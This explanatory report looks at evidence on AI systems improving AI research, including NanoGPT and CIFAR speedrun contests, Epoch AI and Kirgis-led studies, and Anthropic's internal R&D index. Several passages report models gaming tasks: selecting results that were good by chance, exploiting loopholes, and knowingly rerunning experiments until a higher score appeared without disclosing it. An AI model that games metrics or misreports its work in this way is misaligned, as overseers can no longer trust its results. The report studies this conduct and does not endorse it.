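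Google says the faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The kernel had therefore probably taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so making it much faster saved little time overall.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so these gains fed back into the system that found them, but the effect was tiny. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace it grows by 0.7% in less than three days. A slightly shorter training run also doesn't make the next Gemini better at finding improvements unless Google uses the saved time to train it further.

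The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, comes closer to an AI that rewrites itself. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the code that gives its language model tools and instructions, and new versions were kept or discarded based on an automatic test on programming problems. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 31%. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

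In one variant of the experiment, the agent proposing the changes never improved. That variant did worse, which suggests that better agents made better changes and that gains in one round helped the next. However, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the language model and parts of the search process stayed the same throughout. Better tools can bring out more of a model's ability, but once they have, further gains need a better model, and training one takes far more compute than rewriting its tools.

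### A speed contest between agents and people

The NanoGPT speed contest offers a direct comparison between AI agents and human researchers. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

In July 2026 METR used the contest to measure what it calls an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the human on a larger one. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that each 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours of work, which it valued at $2,500.

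The agents started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for its experiments.

| Model | Gain in speed after rechecking | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but they had only selected results that were good by chance. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better, though their gains were partly fragile. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the changes the maintainer would have rejected only stopped training as soon as the model being trained first reached the target.

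The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If each 1% gain cost people only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The more robust finding is that none of the agents gained more than about 1.5%, which is about what one or two human contributions achieve.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs, which bears on the dispute about scarce compute. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. The agents needed more experiments than people did, whereas Davidson hopes AI researchers will need fewer. METR attributes this partly to its own set-up, which gave the agents little reason to economize because they always had access to many chips.

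Other contests suggest that newer models can do more. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts by 18 models at a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Each attempt could run for up to eight days on eight H200 chips. The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, while the best human entry was reported to need 2,600. The agents also knew that a better method existed, whereas researchers at the frontier don't know whether one does. Kirgis and colleagues list Prime Intellect's work on NanoGPT among the cases in which agents beat a human baseline.

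*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar contest to train a small image classifier. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable, a later model, introduced new ideas and also exploited loopholes in the task.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty explain results like METR's by comparing research to picking apples. An AI agent is like a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. The robot leads at first, but it runs out of apples it can reach, and the person eventually overtakes it.

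In their model, the number of apples left is the sum of two parts:

apples left = low apples that neither has picked + high apples that the person has not picked

Suppose a tree starts with 100 apples, 40 of them low enough for a robot to reach, and a person has already picked half of the low apples and half of the high ones. That leaves 20 low apples and 30 high ones. A robot that picks 90% of the low apples it finds gets 18. A second robot of the same kind finds only two low apples and gets one or two. So even if one agent does as much as a person does in a week, two agents may not do as much as a person does in two weeks.

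Tadepalli warned against treating many weak researchers as equal to a strong one. One reason is that if a million AI researchers can all make only the same discoveries, most of them will have nothing left to discover.

The model also predicts that each new agent will cause a single jump in progress, after which progress returns to the speed of the human researchers. In most other models, AI that helps with research makes progress permanently faster. The next jump comes when a better agent can make improvements that the previous one couldn't. If developers release better agents every few months, the jumps may together look like a smooth acceleration.

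Cunningham and Shetty support this with other examples. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had an agent tune the training of a small model on a single H100. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking research. In the NanoGPT contest, two of the AI-generated entries gained about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a training method that a human contestant invented, gained 21%, and companies have since used it for much larger models.

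From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents in early 2026 could make as much progress on a well-studied problem as a professional could in a week to a month. They don't think this rules out a take-off. If each generation of agents can improve the next by more than it was itself improved, progress accelerates without human help. Whether this happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered.

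The main weakness of the model is that its tree never grows, while real discoveries often create new easy problems. When a person invents a new training method, agents have dozens of new settings to tune, so they may stay useful for longer than the model implies. The model also leaves out the help that agents give to human researchers, which may currently matter more than what agents find on their own.

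### Research without a score

All these contests give the agent a number to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that also measures a result but requires a new idea. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither AI had seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

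Epoch AI estimates that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The figure was 35% before Epoch AI corrected for slower training and for the part of the score that came from outside the task's rules. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their recorded reasoning shows that they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. A company that relied on such agents would have to check all their results, which would take up the time of the experts the agents are supposed to replace.

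Models had difficulty implementing the idea as well as coming up with it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training. Astra rebuilt part of it from memory and got the highest score of any model, but still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 stopped trying to rebuild it after several failed experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues set their agents no numerical target. They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to judge the results as they would conference submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for GPUs.

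The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those of the original researchers, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They spent less than half of their budget for running the model, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use the rest.

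The agents could also have other AI systems review their drafts. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, and none recommended accepting a paper. The agents responded by adding caveats to their results instead of redesigning the research, so better criticism alone would not have solved the problem.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and saw nearly all the same failures. An earlier test, *ResearchGym* (2026), found that a GPT-5 agent beat existing methods in only 1 of 15 attempts. It attributed this to impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak ideas. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar problems in much stronger models.

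Agents do better when someone else has defined a score for answers to the research question. In Anthropic's experiment on weak AIs supervising stronger ones, nine automated researchers worked in parallel, each starting from a different direction. Kirgis and colleagues report that the automated researchers outperformed a limited human baseline.

How much this weakness matters depends on how much of AI research can be scored. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both worked on the study, expect agents to make AI systems faster and cheaper, since speed and cost are easy to measure, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. They still concede a good deal to forecasters who expect a take-off, because a software intelligence explosion depends on efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which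 AI rapidly gets better at optimising AI while its other abilities improve much more slowly.

The largest past gains in efficiency, such as the Transformer, came from new ideas that nobody could have found by adjusting an existing program. An agent that improves only what it can score may run out of improvements to make until someone has another such idea.

### What the companies report

AI companies use their models on far larger problems than any outside test includes. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how much of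 it AI did.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from general instructions while people supervise. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check these measurements from inside the company.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable, but the share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also speeds up much of the work that people still lead.

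The share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding agents rose 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI's researchers went from hardly using such agents to using them a lot, but it doesn't measure how much the agents found. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI gave a concrete example in July, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks.

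Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic added in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Yet METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, and the AI Futures Project attributes a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI.

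Such a large gap has several causes. When code takes almost no effort to write, people ask for much more of it, including tools and tests they would never have bothered to write by hand. AI-written code may also be longer than it needs to be. And writing code is only one part of research, so the other parts limit the overall speed-up, however many lines the AI produces.

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be too high. An engineer might spend an hour using AI to build a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. The engineer may report a tenfold speed-up, but might otherwise have spent five minutes on a rough sketch that was nearly as useful. People also easily forget the time they spent correcting the AI or waiting for it. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards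 believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

The models in that trial are now long out of date, and AI almost certainly speeds up such work today, but the trial is still a good reason to treat self-reports with caution. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that an early version of the company's Mythos model made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported an average of about two times. Only 4 of 18 respondents in the Anthropic survey thought the model could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on the tools around it.

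METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

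This is better evidence than a survey, because participants could not inflate the result by choosing different work. It also compares two generations of AI rather than AI with no AI, which is the comparison that matters for self-improvement. A 1.8-fold gain would meet the 15%-per-point threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if Fable 5 scored no more than about four points higher than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index. But this assumes that all of AI research sped up as much as this task did, and AI does best at measurable work like speeding up a program.

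The newest models still fall short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although the two in the title have the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

### Has any gain compounded without more compute?

No AI system has yet been shown to keep building on its own improvements in an open-ended way on a fixed amount of hardware. AlphaZero and the Darwin Gödel Machine built on their own gains, but only within limits their designers had set. AlphaZero could not change how it learned, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language model.

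The NanoGPT results show that newer agents can achieve more on the same budget. Opus 4.1 found no improvement, while Opus 4.8 gained 1.5%. But Anthropic built the newer model with human researchers and a growing supply of chips, and nobody has shown that its predecessor's discoveries made it better. The contest's maintainer also thought most of the agents' improvements would be of little use for training other models, so they would hardly help to build a better agent.

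Anthropic is the strongest candidate for an example of AI improving AI. Claude does a growing share of the work on its successors, and those successors have been improving faster. But Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing, so the company's progress cannot show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips.

A direct test would be to give several generations of AI the same chips and budget for experiments, and let each train the next without human help. If the improvement from one generation to the next kept growing, the gains would be compounding. A company could try this with small models first, though success there might not carry over to large ones.

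There is no example yet of gains from AI-led research compounding, but this is only weak evidence that they never will. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research as recently as February 2026, so until this year there was hardly any AI-led research to observe.
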